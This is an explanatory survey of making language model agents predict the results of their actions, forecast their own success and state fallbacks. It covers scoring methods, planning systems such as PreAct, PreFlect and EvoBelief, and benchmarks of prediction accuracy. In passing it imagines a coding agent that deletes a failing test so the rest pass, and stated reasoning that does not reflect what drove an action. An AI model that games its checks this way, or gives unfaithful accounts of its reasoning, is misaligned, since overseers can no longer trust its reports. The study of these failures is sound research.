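# Requiring AI agents to predict the results of their actions before acting

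## What an agent is asked to predict, and how a prediction is scored

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search, a file edit, a computer command, a message or a purchase, then reads the result and chooses again. Ordinarily, the agent does not have to state what it expects an action to do. A developer can require it to write down beforehand what the action will change, what the agent will do if the action fails, and how likely the agent is to complete the whole task. Developers hope that having to write this down will lead the agent to drop some bad actions before taking them, and that a person or a second program reading the statements can stop some of the rest.

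A developer might ask an agent for a prediction about a piece of software, a forecast of its own success, or a statement about its own conduct. These can look similar in writing, but different evidence is relevant to each, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

### The agent loop and one edit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. That output is an observation, which is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a web page, a test result or an error message.

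Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop's software. Invoices show today's date when a customer leaves the delivery date blank, and the owner wants them to show no date. The agent traces the fault to `parse_date`, a short function that turns text into a date and returns today's date if the text is empty. Changing one line would fix the invoices. But eleven other parts of the program call the same function, and the change would break one of them, the monthly sales report, which treats a blank end date as "up to today". *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing practice tasks for coding agents, calls this a ripple regression, in which a small local change breaks dependent code elsewhere in the program.

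The agent could instead make the edit and check the result afterwards. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another coding agent, gives the usual order as gathering context, acting and then verifying. That is often good enough for a file on the owner's machine, since Claude Code saves a copy before each edit and can restore it. These copies don't cover a remote database or a live deployment, where the agent may see the result only after the damage is done. Even within the shop's own code, checking afterwards can be slow or incomplete. *TDAD* (2026), which presents a tool for working out what a change will affect before the agent makes it, points out that in a large codebase, running every test is too slow, and running only the tests near the changed file misses indirect dependencies. An agent that could predict trouble in the sales report would know which test to run,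 or would make the repair somewhere else.

### Three predictions about the same edit

An outcome prediction is a statement, made before an action, of what that action will change or return. For example, before editing `parse_date`, an agent might write, "After this edit the new invoice test will pass, and all 212 existing tests will still pass." One test run can refute this prediction, since any failure would make it false. A prediction has to rule out some results to be testable. "The edit will improve date handling" is too vague because it is compatible with almost any test result.

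The agent might also write a success forecast, such as "I have an 80% chance of completing this task." *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and defines it as the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a particular task, given the information available at the time of asking. That information may be the task description alone, or may include the code, a record of half the work or the finished change. One task can therefore have several success forecasts, which may differ.

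Refuting a forecast of success requires a standard of success other than the agent's own report. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses tests that the agent never sees. Tests of the new behaviour must fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and every test that passed before must still pass. Refuting a forecast also requires many tasks. A forecast of 80% allows for one failure in five, so a single failure does not contradict it, but only 40 successes in 100 tasks with that forecast would.

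An outcome prediction differs from a success forecast because the prediction can easily be wrong when the task succeeds, or right when it fails. For example, the sales report test might fail, contrary to the prediction, but the agent could then read the failure, restore `parse_date`, put the repair in the invoice page and complete the task. If no visible test covers the sales report, all 212 tests could pass as the agent predicted, but the task would fail when a hidden test detects the broken report.

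A third statement might be, "If an existing test fails after my edit, I will repair the code and leave the test alone." This is a self-prediction, a model's statement of how it would behave in a described situation. Checking it means putting the model in that situation and recording what it does. Since the same model can act differently from one run to the next, a fair check takes several runs. The shop's test results are not enough, because an agent that deletes the failing test may finish with every remaining test passing even though its self-prediction was false.

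A contingency is similar. It is a stated fallback of the form "if the result is X, I will do Y". In this example, the agent could write, "If the sales report test fails, I will restore the function and handle blank dates in the invoice page." A contingency includes a claim about what the agent will do later, which one can check only in runs where the sales report test fails. It is also a plan, and an agent may follow a bad plan exactly, so whether the agent kept to its fallback is a separate question from whether the fallback was good.

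Anything that predicts the next observation from the history and a proposed action is usually called a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, defines one as a function from a state and a candidate action to a written description of the next state. The description may be complete (the entire printout of the test run) or give only the change ("one test in the sales report now fails"). The world model may be a separate model trained to predict outcomes, a program, or the agent itself answering a question. If the agent is its own world model, the same oversight can spoil both the action and the prediction. An agent that never looked up which code calls `parse_date` will propose editing the function and also predict that nothing breaks.

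Li and colleagues stress that such a prediction is counterfactual, since it concerns what would happen if the agent took the action. This makes some predictions hard to score. If the agent abandons an edit because it predicts damage, the edit goes untested, and nobody learns whether the damage would have occurred.

A stated prediction or reason is faithful if it played a part in producing the action. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that the reasoning a model writes out for a forecast may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. In the shop example, the agent may write "nothing else will break" and then edit the function, even though it would have made the same edit after writing the opposite. Accuracy doesn't show whether a prediction was faithful, because an agent can make a true prediction without using it,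 or act on a false one. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the statement, or the evidence behind it, and check whether the agent's action changes.

### Scoring a probability

The standard scores require a stated probability and a yes-or-no result for each case. They work directly for success forecasts, and also for outcome predictions that include a probability, such as "95% that all existing tests still pass".

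Forecasts can be good in two different ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a forecaster as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p turn out correct. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, so it depends only on the order of the stated probabilities.

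Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. One sorts the forecasts into bins, say 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and in each bin takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share of successes in the bin − average forecast in the bin|

where n is the number of forecasts in the bin and N the number overall. Zero is the best value. The result depends on the bins, sometimes badly. Let an agent forecast 0.5 on five tasks and complete all five, then forecast 0.9 on five more and complete two. With the two groups in separate bins, each gap is 0.5 and so is the ECE. With all ten in one wide bin, the average forecast is 0.7, the share of successes is 0.7, and the ECE is zero.

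The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. Calibration and discrimination both affect it.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as the share of bets one would win by repeatedly drawing one success and one failure at random and betting that the success had the higher forecast. A score of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC is undefined when all the tasks succeed or all fail. Ties usually count as half a win, the convention in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015). The treatment of ties matters when an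 agent keeps stating the same few round numbers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula that gives ties no credit, so a set of identical forecasts would score 0 rather than 0.5. The paper also reports one minus the ECE and one minus the Brier score, so that higher is always better, and readers have to convert these figures before comparing them with others.

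### Ten tasks, and the same forecast for each

An agent attempts ten tasks and completes four. Before each it forecast a success probability of 0.8.

All ten forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.4, so the ECE is 0.4. For the Brier score, each of the four successes contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the six failures contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 4.00 and an average of 0.40. The four successes and six failures make 24 pairs, all tied, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5.

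If the agent instead forecasts 0.4 for every task, the ECE drops to zero. The four successes contribute 0.36 each and the six failures 0.16 each, which totals 2.40 and gives a Brier score of 0.24. AUROC is still 0.5. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a user decide which of the ten tasks to hand to the agent. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating the confidence that language models state, reports AUROC alongside the other two scores because a forecaster can be calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures.

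A third set of forecasts has the opposite fault. It assigns 0.9 to each of the four tasks that succeed and 0.7 to each of the six that fail.

| Forecasts on the ten tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the successes, 0.7 for the failures | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 have the worst ECE in the table, yet an owner who accepted only work with a forecast above 0.8 would accept exactly the four good results. They are also easier to correct than ten identical forecasts. A record of past outcomes would show that work this agent forecasts at 0.7 fails, and the owner could adjust those forecasts accordingly. Adjusting ten identical forecasts the same way would leave them identical, so it couldn't separate good results from bad ones.

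The Brier scores in the first two rows can be split into two parts. If the forecast is always f and the share of successes is s, the score is (f − s)² + s(1 − s). With f = 0.8 and s = 0.4, that is 0.16 + 0.24. The first part is zero only when f equals s, which is a simple case of why this kind of score rewards honest probabilities. The second part depends only on the tasks, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the success rate. When 40% of attempts succeed, the second part is 0.24, and a forecaster can score lower only by distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. When 90% succeed, it is 0.09, which anyone can score by always answering 0.9.

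### Success in one attempt and in several

To find out whether predicting makes an agent better at its work, one also needs a measure of the work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularised pass@k, which they took from earlier work: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The plain success rate is pass@1. To estimate pass@k for a task, they make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and compute

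pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. Averaging over tasks gives the figure for a benchmark.

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice repair eight times, each time from a fresh copy of the code, and succeeds six times. Then pass@1 is 0.75, and pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks, adds a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The same eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54.

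Pass@1 is usually the figure that matters for an agent acting on a live system, because there may be no second attempt, and pass@k assumes that something can pick out the good attempt afterwards. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the gap between the two reflects solutions the agent can produce but does not produce consistently. If a world model could tell the good attempts from the bad before any took effect, choosing among k attempts could raise the success rate from pass@1 to at most pass@k.

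### What has to be true for the requirement to work

Requiring predictions raises three questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether an agent that must predict before acting completes more tasks, or does less damage, than the same agent without the requirement. The second is whether its predictions are right, and the third is whether they influence its actions. Writing a prediction might lead the agent to look up which code calls `parse_date`, and so improve its edit, even if the prediction turns out wrong. An accurate prediction that did not influence the agent would not change the edit, but it could still warn the shop's owner in time to stop the edit.

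## Asking for a prediction and a fallback at every step

Checking an action's result against a prediction is about fifty years older than language model agents. In the early 1970s, the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms, and a program called STRIPS that planned its actions. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that STRIPS needed three things for each action: a precondition, a list of statements the action makes false (the delete list) and a list of statements it makes true (the add list). For example, the robot can go through a door from room 1 to room 2 if it is in room 1 and the door connects the rooms. The delete list removes the robot's old location, and the add list puts it in room 2. Together, the two lists are a prediction of the action's outcome, though a programmer wrote them, not the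 robot.

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and monitored it. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) first described how it worked. For each point in the plan, PLANEX computed a "kernel", the set of statements that had to be true at that point for the rest of the plan to work and achieve the goal. It checked only these statements, not every expected effect. Before every step, it searched backwards from the end of the plan for a kernel that was currently true. If the final kernel was true, the task was finished. If an earlier one was true, PLANEX executed the action that followed it. If none was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

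Fikes works through a scenario in which the robot must bring three boxes together, but its map puts box 1 in the wrong place and shows a closed door as open. The robot drives towards box 1, bumps into a box it did not know about, adds it to the map and tries again by another route. Box 1 is not there. The robot takes a picture, which shows box 1 already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. On the way to box 3 the robot finds the door closed. No kernel is now true, so STRIPS plans a new route through two other doors. A failed expectation could lead PLANEX to repeat a step, skip one or plan again.

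These programs could check their predictions more easily than language model agents can. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later planner that assumes new information arrives as predicates, logical statements that a program can compare directly with what it expected. A language model agent receives text such as a web page or an error message, and usually the same model has to judge whether that text matches its prediction.

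### PreAct

Many language model agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which dates from 2022. The model writes a thought before each action, and the thought stays in the history along with the action and the observation. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PreAct*, added a prediction to this loop. Their prompt for household tasks works as follows:

1. The model writes a thought about the situation and its plan.
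2. It chooses an action.
3. It lists the broad types of feedback the environment might give, and for each one a measure for dealing with it.
4. The environment returns the real observation.
5. If the observation fits none of the listed types, the model has to consider why in its next thought, and revise the plan.

In the shop example, the agent would edit `parse_date` and then write something like "1. All tests pass: finish. 2. A date test fails: read the failure and correct the edit." Each entry pairs a possible outcome with the agent's planned response. If the sales report then failed, the result would match neither entry, and the agent would have to ask itself what it had missed. The list is a weak prediction because it gives no probabilities and a long enough list covers almost any outcome.

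Fu and colleagues compared PreAct with ReAct on four sets of tasks from AgentBench, a collection of tests for agents. These are the test results with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023:

| Tasks | Number | ReAct | PreAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (text simulation) | 50 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| Operating system | 144 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| Database | 300 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 100 | 29.0 | 24.9 |

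The first three rows show success rates in percent. The last row shows the share of each puzzle's solution that the agent worked out, excluding games in which the model kept refusing to answer. With the older GPT-3.5, PreAct led on all four tests by 3 to 8 points.

The ten-point household gain amounts to only five tasks. Some of it may come from extra thinking rather than predicting, because the ReAct prompt for these tasks let the model skip the thought and encouraged it to act directly, while the PreAct prompt required a thought every time. The operating system prompts are better matched, since both require a thought at every step, but the gain there is eight tasks out of 144, which could be luck.

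The gain also shrank when both agents used Reflexion, a method in which the model, after failing a task, writes down what probably went wrong and tries again using that note. GPT-4 then scored 78 with ReAct and 80 with PreAct on the household tasks, 48.6 and 50.0 on the operating system tasks, and 58.0 and 58.3 on the database tasks. That is a difference of one or two tasks in each set. Predicting may help in some of the same ways as reviewing a failed attempt. If so, it would help most when the agent gets only one attempt.

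#### Keeping old predictions in view

In PreAct the prediction comes after the action, so it can influence only later steps, and only if the model still sees it. Fu and colleagues varied how many old predictions stayed in the history. On the household tasks, GPT-4 succeeded on 66% with none, 70% with only the latest and 74% with all of them. The corresponding figures were 40.9%, 42.3% and 43.1% on the operating system tasks, and 50%, 51% and 51.3% on the database tasks. Success rose with the number of predictions kept in all three sets, which is some evidence that the model used them. However, the increases are small. Each increase on the household tasks amounts to two tasks, and the paper's main results differ by the same amount for the full-history setting, reporting 78% instead of 74%.

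Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to the diversity of the agent's reasoning. An agent that has to imagine several results may consider more courses of action and be less likely to repeat one that failed. In one database task, for example, both agents used a column name that did not exist. The ReAct agent kept using it, while the PreAct agent looked up the real names. To test the idea, they showed GPT-4 pairs of runs on the same task and asked it to score the diversity of each. PreAct scored higher in at least 45% of cases on every set and ReAct in at most 34%. GPT-4 also gave PreAct higher marks for the direction of its plans, 2.30 against 1.91 on a scale from −1 to 3. People marking the same decisions agreed exactly with GPT-4 half the time. These results fit the diversity explanation but don't establish it, because a more successful run may look more varied and better directed for other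 reasons.

#### Whether the content of the predictions mattered

Fu and colleagues never scored the predictions for accuracy, so the results can't show whether better predictors gained more. The main comparison also didn't control for the extra text that PreAct made the model write. A model that writes more before its next action often does better, whatever it writes about.

In a smaller experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Fu and colleagues replaced PreAct's predictions with random ones taken from the same round of other questions. They ran each version five times on the same 100 questions. Both ReAct and PreAct sampled several actions at each step and selected one. The average score was 64.6 for ReAct, 69.4 for PreAct, 66.6 for PreAct with half its predictions replaced and 64.0 with all of them replaced. PreAct therefore lost its advantage over ReAct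 when its predictions had nothing to do with the question, although the amount of text was similar.

This suggests that the content of the predictions matters, but the five scores with fully random predictions range from 55 to 69, so their average is rough. Random predictions are also misleading, so they could have confused the model and cancelled a real benefit of writing more. A fairer control would have the model write the same number of words of neutral text.

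### Stating the fallback in advance

PreAct asks for predictions and contingencies together, so its results mostly can't show how much each one helps. Contingencies in particular are worth asking for because agents have been poor at finding another way when their first choice fails. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions using different functions. In one condition, the researchers disabled the first suitable function the agent called and used an error message to tell it to try a different one. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o and from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

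These models are now old, and none of them had to state a fallback beforehand. The error analysis gives reason to doubt that stating one would have been enough. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When one of the models, Qwen2.5, was given only the three relevant functions, disabling one reduced its performance only slightly. The agents mainly struggled to find an alternative. A fallback such as "if this function fails, I will use another" would not have helped them find one, although a request for a specific alternative might have prompted them to search earlier.

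Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, required their agent to give specific alternatives but not to predict the results of its actions. After the agent chose an action on a web page, the program prompted it for alternatives in case that choice was wrong. The program stored these and executed the first choice. The agent then judged whether the result fitted the current part of its plan. If it didn't, the program returned to the earlier page and tried a stored alternative. For example, when looking for a picture frame among several past orders, the agent opened one order, found no frame, went back and opened another.

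This agent completed 23.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, after seven rounds of attempts. An agent that made a plan and acted on it without stored alternatives completed 19.8%. A third agent also searched through alternatives, but got them by sampling the model repeatedly instead of asking the follow-up question. It completed 22.7%, or six or seven fewer tasks than the first agent. So most of the benefit seems to come from having alternatives and being able to go back, and little from how the agent produces them. Going back is easy when the agent is only reading a website, but an agent that has sent a message or deleted a record can't undo that by returning to the previous page.

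#### Reviewing the plan before starting

Another approach is to check the whole plan for errors before the first action. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) first made a list of errors to check for. They ran an agent three times on each of a set of practice questions, then had a language model identify what was wrong with the failed plans for questions that had both successes and failures. They merged the results and did some editing by hand, which left three errors: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading a source too superficially. When the agent gets a new task, a reviewer (the same model with a different prompt) compares its plan with this list and rewrites the plan if it finds one of the errors.

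The agent can also make a new plan when it gets stuck, and the reviewer checks that plan too. In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it proposed fetching an image of the site from an internet archive. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's browsing tool could not retrieve images and changed the plan to reading the archived page's source text, which led to the answer.

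On the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the review and re-planning together raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4.1 from 46.1% to 58.2%, and of one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 59.4%. Reflexion, which reviews failures afterwards, brought the GPT-4.1 agent to 49.7%. The model calls cost about 18% more than for the plain agent. Removing parts of the system gave these results with GPT-4.1:

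| Agent | GAIA success (%) |
|---|---|
| No review, no re-planning | 46.1 |
| Review without the list of errors, with re-planning | 50.3 |
| Review with the list, no re-planning | 51.5 |
| Review with the list, with re-planning | 58.2 |

A general instruction to look for problems helped much less than a short list of errors this kind of agent had made before. The reviewer also reported an error in about 74% of the plans it examined. Since the plain agent completed almost half the tasks, many of the flagged plans would probably have worked. Flagging them does little harm when the only consequence is a rewritten plan, but a reviewer that could stop the agent would need to be more selective.

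PreFlect does not require the agent to plan for contingencies in the strict sense. The agent thinks of using the archive after it finds that the site is gone, rather than writing "if the site is gone, I will use the archive" at the start.

#### Testing if-then branches separately

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of fallbacks by comparing language model agents that write only predictions with agents that write both predictions and fallbacks. PreAct's test on lateral thinking puzzles comes closest, though it apparently wasn't designed for this purpose. In these puzzles, the agent asks questions that the host can answer only with "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or "redundant". The possible replies are known in advance, so the agent has nothing to predict, and the prompt adds only a plan for each reply. Adding these plans lowered GPT-4's test score from 29.0 to 24.9 and raised GPT-3.5's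 from 11.0 to 14.1. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's safety training, which led it to refuse to continue with some of the more gruesome puzzles, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Outside language models, *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows what a proper test would look like. Its planner controls simulated movement tasks in which a fall can't be undone. The experiment tests all eight on/off combinations of three components, which separates the effect of branching on later observations from the effect of sampling several possible futures. On four tasks with a hazard, removing the sampled futures lowered success by 17.5 to 26.5 points. Branching could not help on those tasks because no observation warns of the fall in time to change the plan.

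The same condition applies to a coding agent. A fallback is useful when a test of the sales report fails, because the shop doesn't yet depend on the new code. But if the agent deletes the customer database, a fallback is useful only if a copy exists. Without a copy, the agent must predict the loss before acting and choose a different action.

### Learning from a failed prediction

In PreAct a surprise affects the rest of one task and is then lost. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a system that keeps what the surprise revealed. The language model itself does not change. EvoBelief stores what it learns outside the model, as hypotheses of the form

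C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, result Y will follow.

Before each action, the model predicts the outcome. If the outcome contradicts the prediction, EvoBelief forms one or more hypotheses to explain it. In the shop, an agent that expected every test to pass and saw the sales report fail might form the hypothesis "changing what a function returns for a blank date breaks other code that passes it blank dates". This hypothesis does not yet influence predictions. Support can come from later tasks that happen to test it, or from an experiment, in which the agent takes an action to find out what happens. Before the experiment starts, EvoBelief sets what would count for and against the hypothesis.

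In most of the tests, a hypothesis becomes a rule once observations from at least two episodes, involving at least two different sets of objects, support it. At least one of these observations must be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced, and the surprise that prompted the hypothesis is never enough alone. The rule can then change a prediction, and through it the choice of action. Later counterexamples narrow the rule or remove it. The model that proposes actions never reads the rules. A program applies them and replaces the proposed action when a rule requires it, so a corrected prediction can change the action whether or not the model takes it into account.

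One run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, shows the effect. The agent was holding a mug that it had to cool, and it was across the kitchen from the fridge. Without learned rules, it predicted that the command to cool the mug would work, but nothing happened, and it ran out of steps without recovering. EvoBelief had already learned, from earlier cases with bread and then lettuce, that cooling works only at the open fridge. It predicted that the command would fail, sent the agent to the fridge first and completed the task in ten decisions.

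#### Results with and without revised predictions

The experiments compare EvoBelief with several other agents. The most useful comparison is with "Frozen WM" (frozen world model), which has the same proposing model and the same initial predictions but never learns a rule. ITP-I ("imagine then plan") simulates several steps ahead with a world model that is also fixed. WorldEvolver updates its world model from mismatches and from a memory of past events, but doesn't require independent support as EvoBelief does. The table gives success rates in percent on the 134 ALFWorld tasks and on 90 tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. In the lower half of the table, every agent could also see up to four relevant events from earlier tasks.

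| Agent | ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | | | | |
| ReAct | 33.6 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| ITP-I | 29.9 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| Frozen WM | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| **With memory** | | | | |
| ReAct | 45.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
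| ITP-I | 35.1 | 40.3 | 47.8 | 42.2 |
| WorldEvolver | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Frozen WM | 57.5 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 58.9 |
| EvoBelief | 68.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.2 |

Predictions that the agent never revised had mixed effects. Without memory, Frozen WM beat ReAct by 9 points in one column and 12 in another, trailed it by 9 in a third, and roughly matched it in the fourth. ITP-I did worse than ReAct in all eight comparisons. These results are what one would expect if a model's predictions help where its general knowledge fits the environment and hurt where it doesn't. In the mug example, the wrong prediction came from the same assumption as the wrong action, so it gave the agent no reason to reconsider.

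EvoBelief beat Frozen WM in every column, by 11 to 31 points, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences. Its lead over WorldEvolver is less certain, because five of those eight differences are too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The evidence is therefore stronger for learning from failed predictions in some form than for EvoBelief's particular way of doing it.

The gains also came from different sources in the two environments. In ALFWorld, EvoBelief ran no experiments, so the improvement came from rules it learned during ordinary tasks. These rules changed 1,115 decisions across the four ALFWorld settings (two models, each with and without memory), and in 907 of them the next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect. Most of the rest were inconclusive, typically because the agent reached a cupboard as predicted but found it closed and couldn't see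 inside. In ScienceWorld with GPT-5.4 and no memory, the agent used 424 steps for experiments and made only 14 decisions under learned rules. The benefit there came mostly from running experiments when the result would affect the next decision.

#### When the environment changes

Failed predictions can also reveal that a rule no longer holds. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms, keys and doors. Over 40 episodes the agent had to open a locked door, and after the twentieth a different key began to work without the agent being told. In one run, the rule about the blue key failed in two episodes, so EvoBelief dropped it and soon found by experiment that the green key now worked. On the two harder versions of the task, EvoBelief completed 79% of episodes and Frozen WM fewer than 1%. The researchers built those versions around steps that a language model would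 not predict, which explains the large gap. On a milder version, the figures were about 81% and 49%.

Removing either the experiments or the learned rules from EvoBelief reduced its success on MiniGrid to Frozen WM's level. When EvoBelief learned rules but could not act on them, it still completed 57% of episodes, against 70% for the full system on the same episodes, because the experiments often took the agent most of the way to the goal. The requirement for independent support made almost no difference, as an agent that acted on a rule after a single supporting case completed 68%. Wang, Yuan and colleagues report this as a null result and note that MiniGrid is deterministic, so one observation is as good as several. The requirement should matter more where results vary by chance. The researchers suggest that statistical tests would have to replace simple counts in those settings.

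They also expect that experiments outside a simulation would need a person's approval or limits on risk. In a game, trying the wrong key wastes one step, but an agent that tested a hypothesis about blank dates on the shop's live records could cause the damage it was trying to learn to predict.

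## How accurately language models predict what an action will do

EvoBelief improved its agents by correcting wrong predictions. It is hard to say how often models' predictions are wrong, because published accuracy scores range from 0% to more than 99%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers grade predictions and in how much prior information the predictor has about the environment.

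### Matching the whole state

The strictest way to grade a prediction is to require the predicted state to match the real one in every detail. Wang, Todd and colleagues used this standard in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024). They applied it to ByteSized32-State-Prediction, their collection of 76,369 transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) from 31 small text games about everyday science. GPT-4 received a game's rules, a list of every object with its properties, and an action, and had to write out the next state.

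In June 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed. Transitions in which nothing changed were easier. When GPT-4 used rules written by a person and had to write only the differences between the states before and after an action, it got 73.9% of the unchanged cases right and 51.6% of the changed ones. *RLVR-World* (2025) found a wider gap on the same data with a model trained for the task, which got 73.6% of the unchanged cases right and 33.1% of the changed ones. An overall score therefore depends on how many actions in the test do nothing, since a program that always answered "no change" would get all of those right and all the others wrong.

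Four of the researchers also tried the task and scored 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49%. They used only the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, and chose examples so that GPT-4 would fail about half. The comparison shows that people can do the task, but the gap between people and GPT-4 may be smaller on ordinary examples.

Exact matching also treats every difference as equally bad. A prediction fails whether it words a room's description differently or leaves out the key the agent needs. The problem is worse for real software, where the output may include the time of day or a random process number that no model could predict.

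### Recognising the result

An easier test is to show a model some possible results and have it pick the real one. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *R-WoM* with steps from WebArena and from OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer. The model saw a screen and an action, then chose between the true next screen and whichever other screen from the same run had the most similar wording. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%.

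Recognising the correct result from two candidate screens is easier than predicting it, because the candidates supply all the detail. The wrong screen also came from a different point in the run, so a model could sometimes reject it without knowing exactly what the action does.

The same models did much worse at planning a whole task. Mei and colleagues had them write out full procedures, which a language model compared with procedures based on tutorials for the software. Only 50% to 65% matched. These figures don't show how quickly errors build up, because writing a plan differs from choosing between two screens. When the models could read relevant tutorials first, 85% to 95% of their procedures matched. Some of that improvement may come from copying, but it suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of the particular software. All six planning scores are multiples of 5%, so the sample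 may have been as small as 20 tasks.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) describes a harder version of the recognition test, in which the predictor never sees the candidates. It reads a web page and an action, and describes what will happen. A separate language model, the judge, then receives only this description and two pages: the one the action led to, and one that a different action led to from the same starting page. The prediction is correct if the judge picks the right page. The data contain 30,920 such pairs.

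With Qwen3-32B as the judge, GPT-4o scored 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% before training and 80.8% after training on this matching task. When the same model was trained on the same data to write out the whole next page, it scored 47.8%. Most of the text on a full page is unchanged by the action, and the one useful difference is easy to miss or get wrong.

The low score for GPT-4o, an old model by September 2026, may partly reflect its style of description, since the small Qwen model that beat it was scored by a judge from the Qwen family. The trained model's score is more reliable, because it stayed between 79% and 82% with judges from two other families. However, a description can pass with one distinguishing detail right and everything else wrong, which may be enough for choosing between two actions but would not be enough for a person who wants to know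 everything an action will change.

### Using a language model as the judge

A judge can also compare a full prediction with the real observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced AgentWorldBench, which has 2,170 steps from real agent runs in seven kinds of environment. GPT-5.2 marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The score is the average mark, rescaled to 0–100.

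Some details of an observation can't be predicted, so the judge's instructions divide its content into three kinds. Anything that follows from the action, such as the result of a calculation, has to match exactly. Details of the environment that the predictor couldn't have known, such as the installed version of a program, only have to be plausible. Times and process numbers also only have to be plausible.

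The table lists some of the scores from June 2026. The last two rows show the same model before and after the Qwen team trained it to predict observations.

| Predictor | Tool calls | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
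| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |

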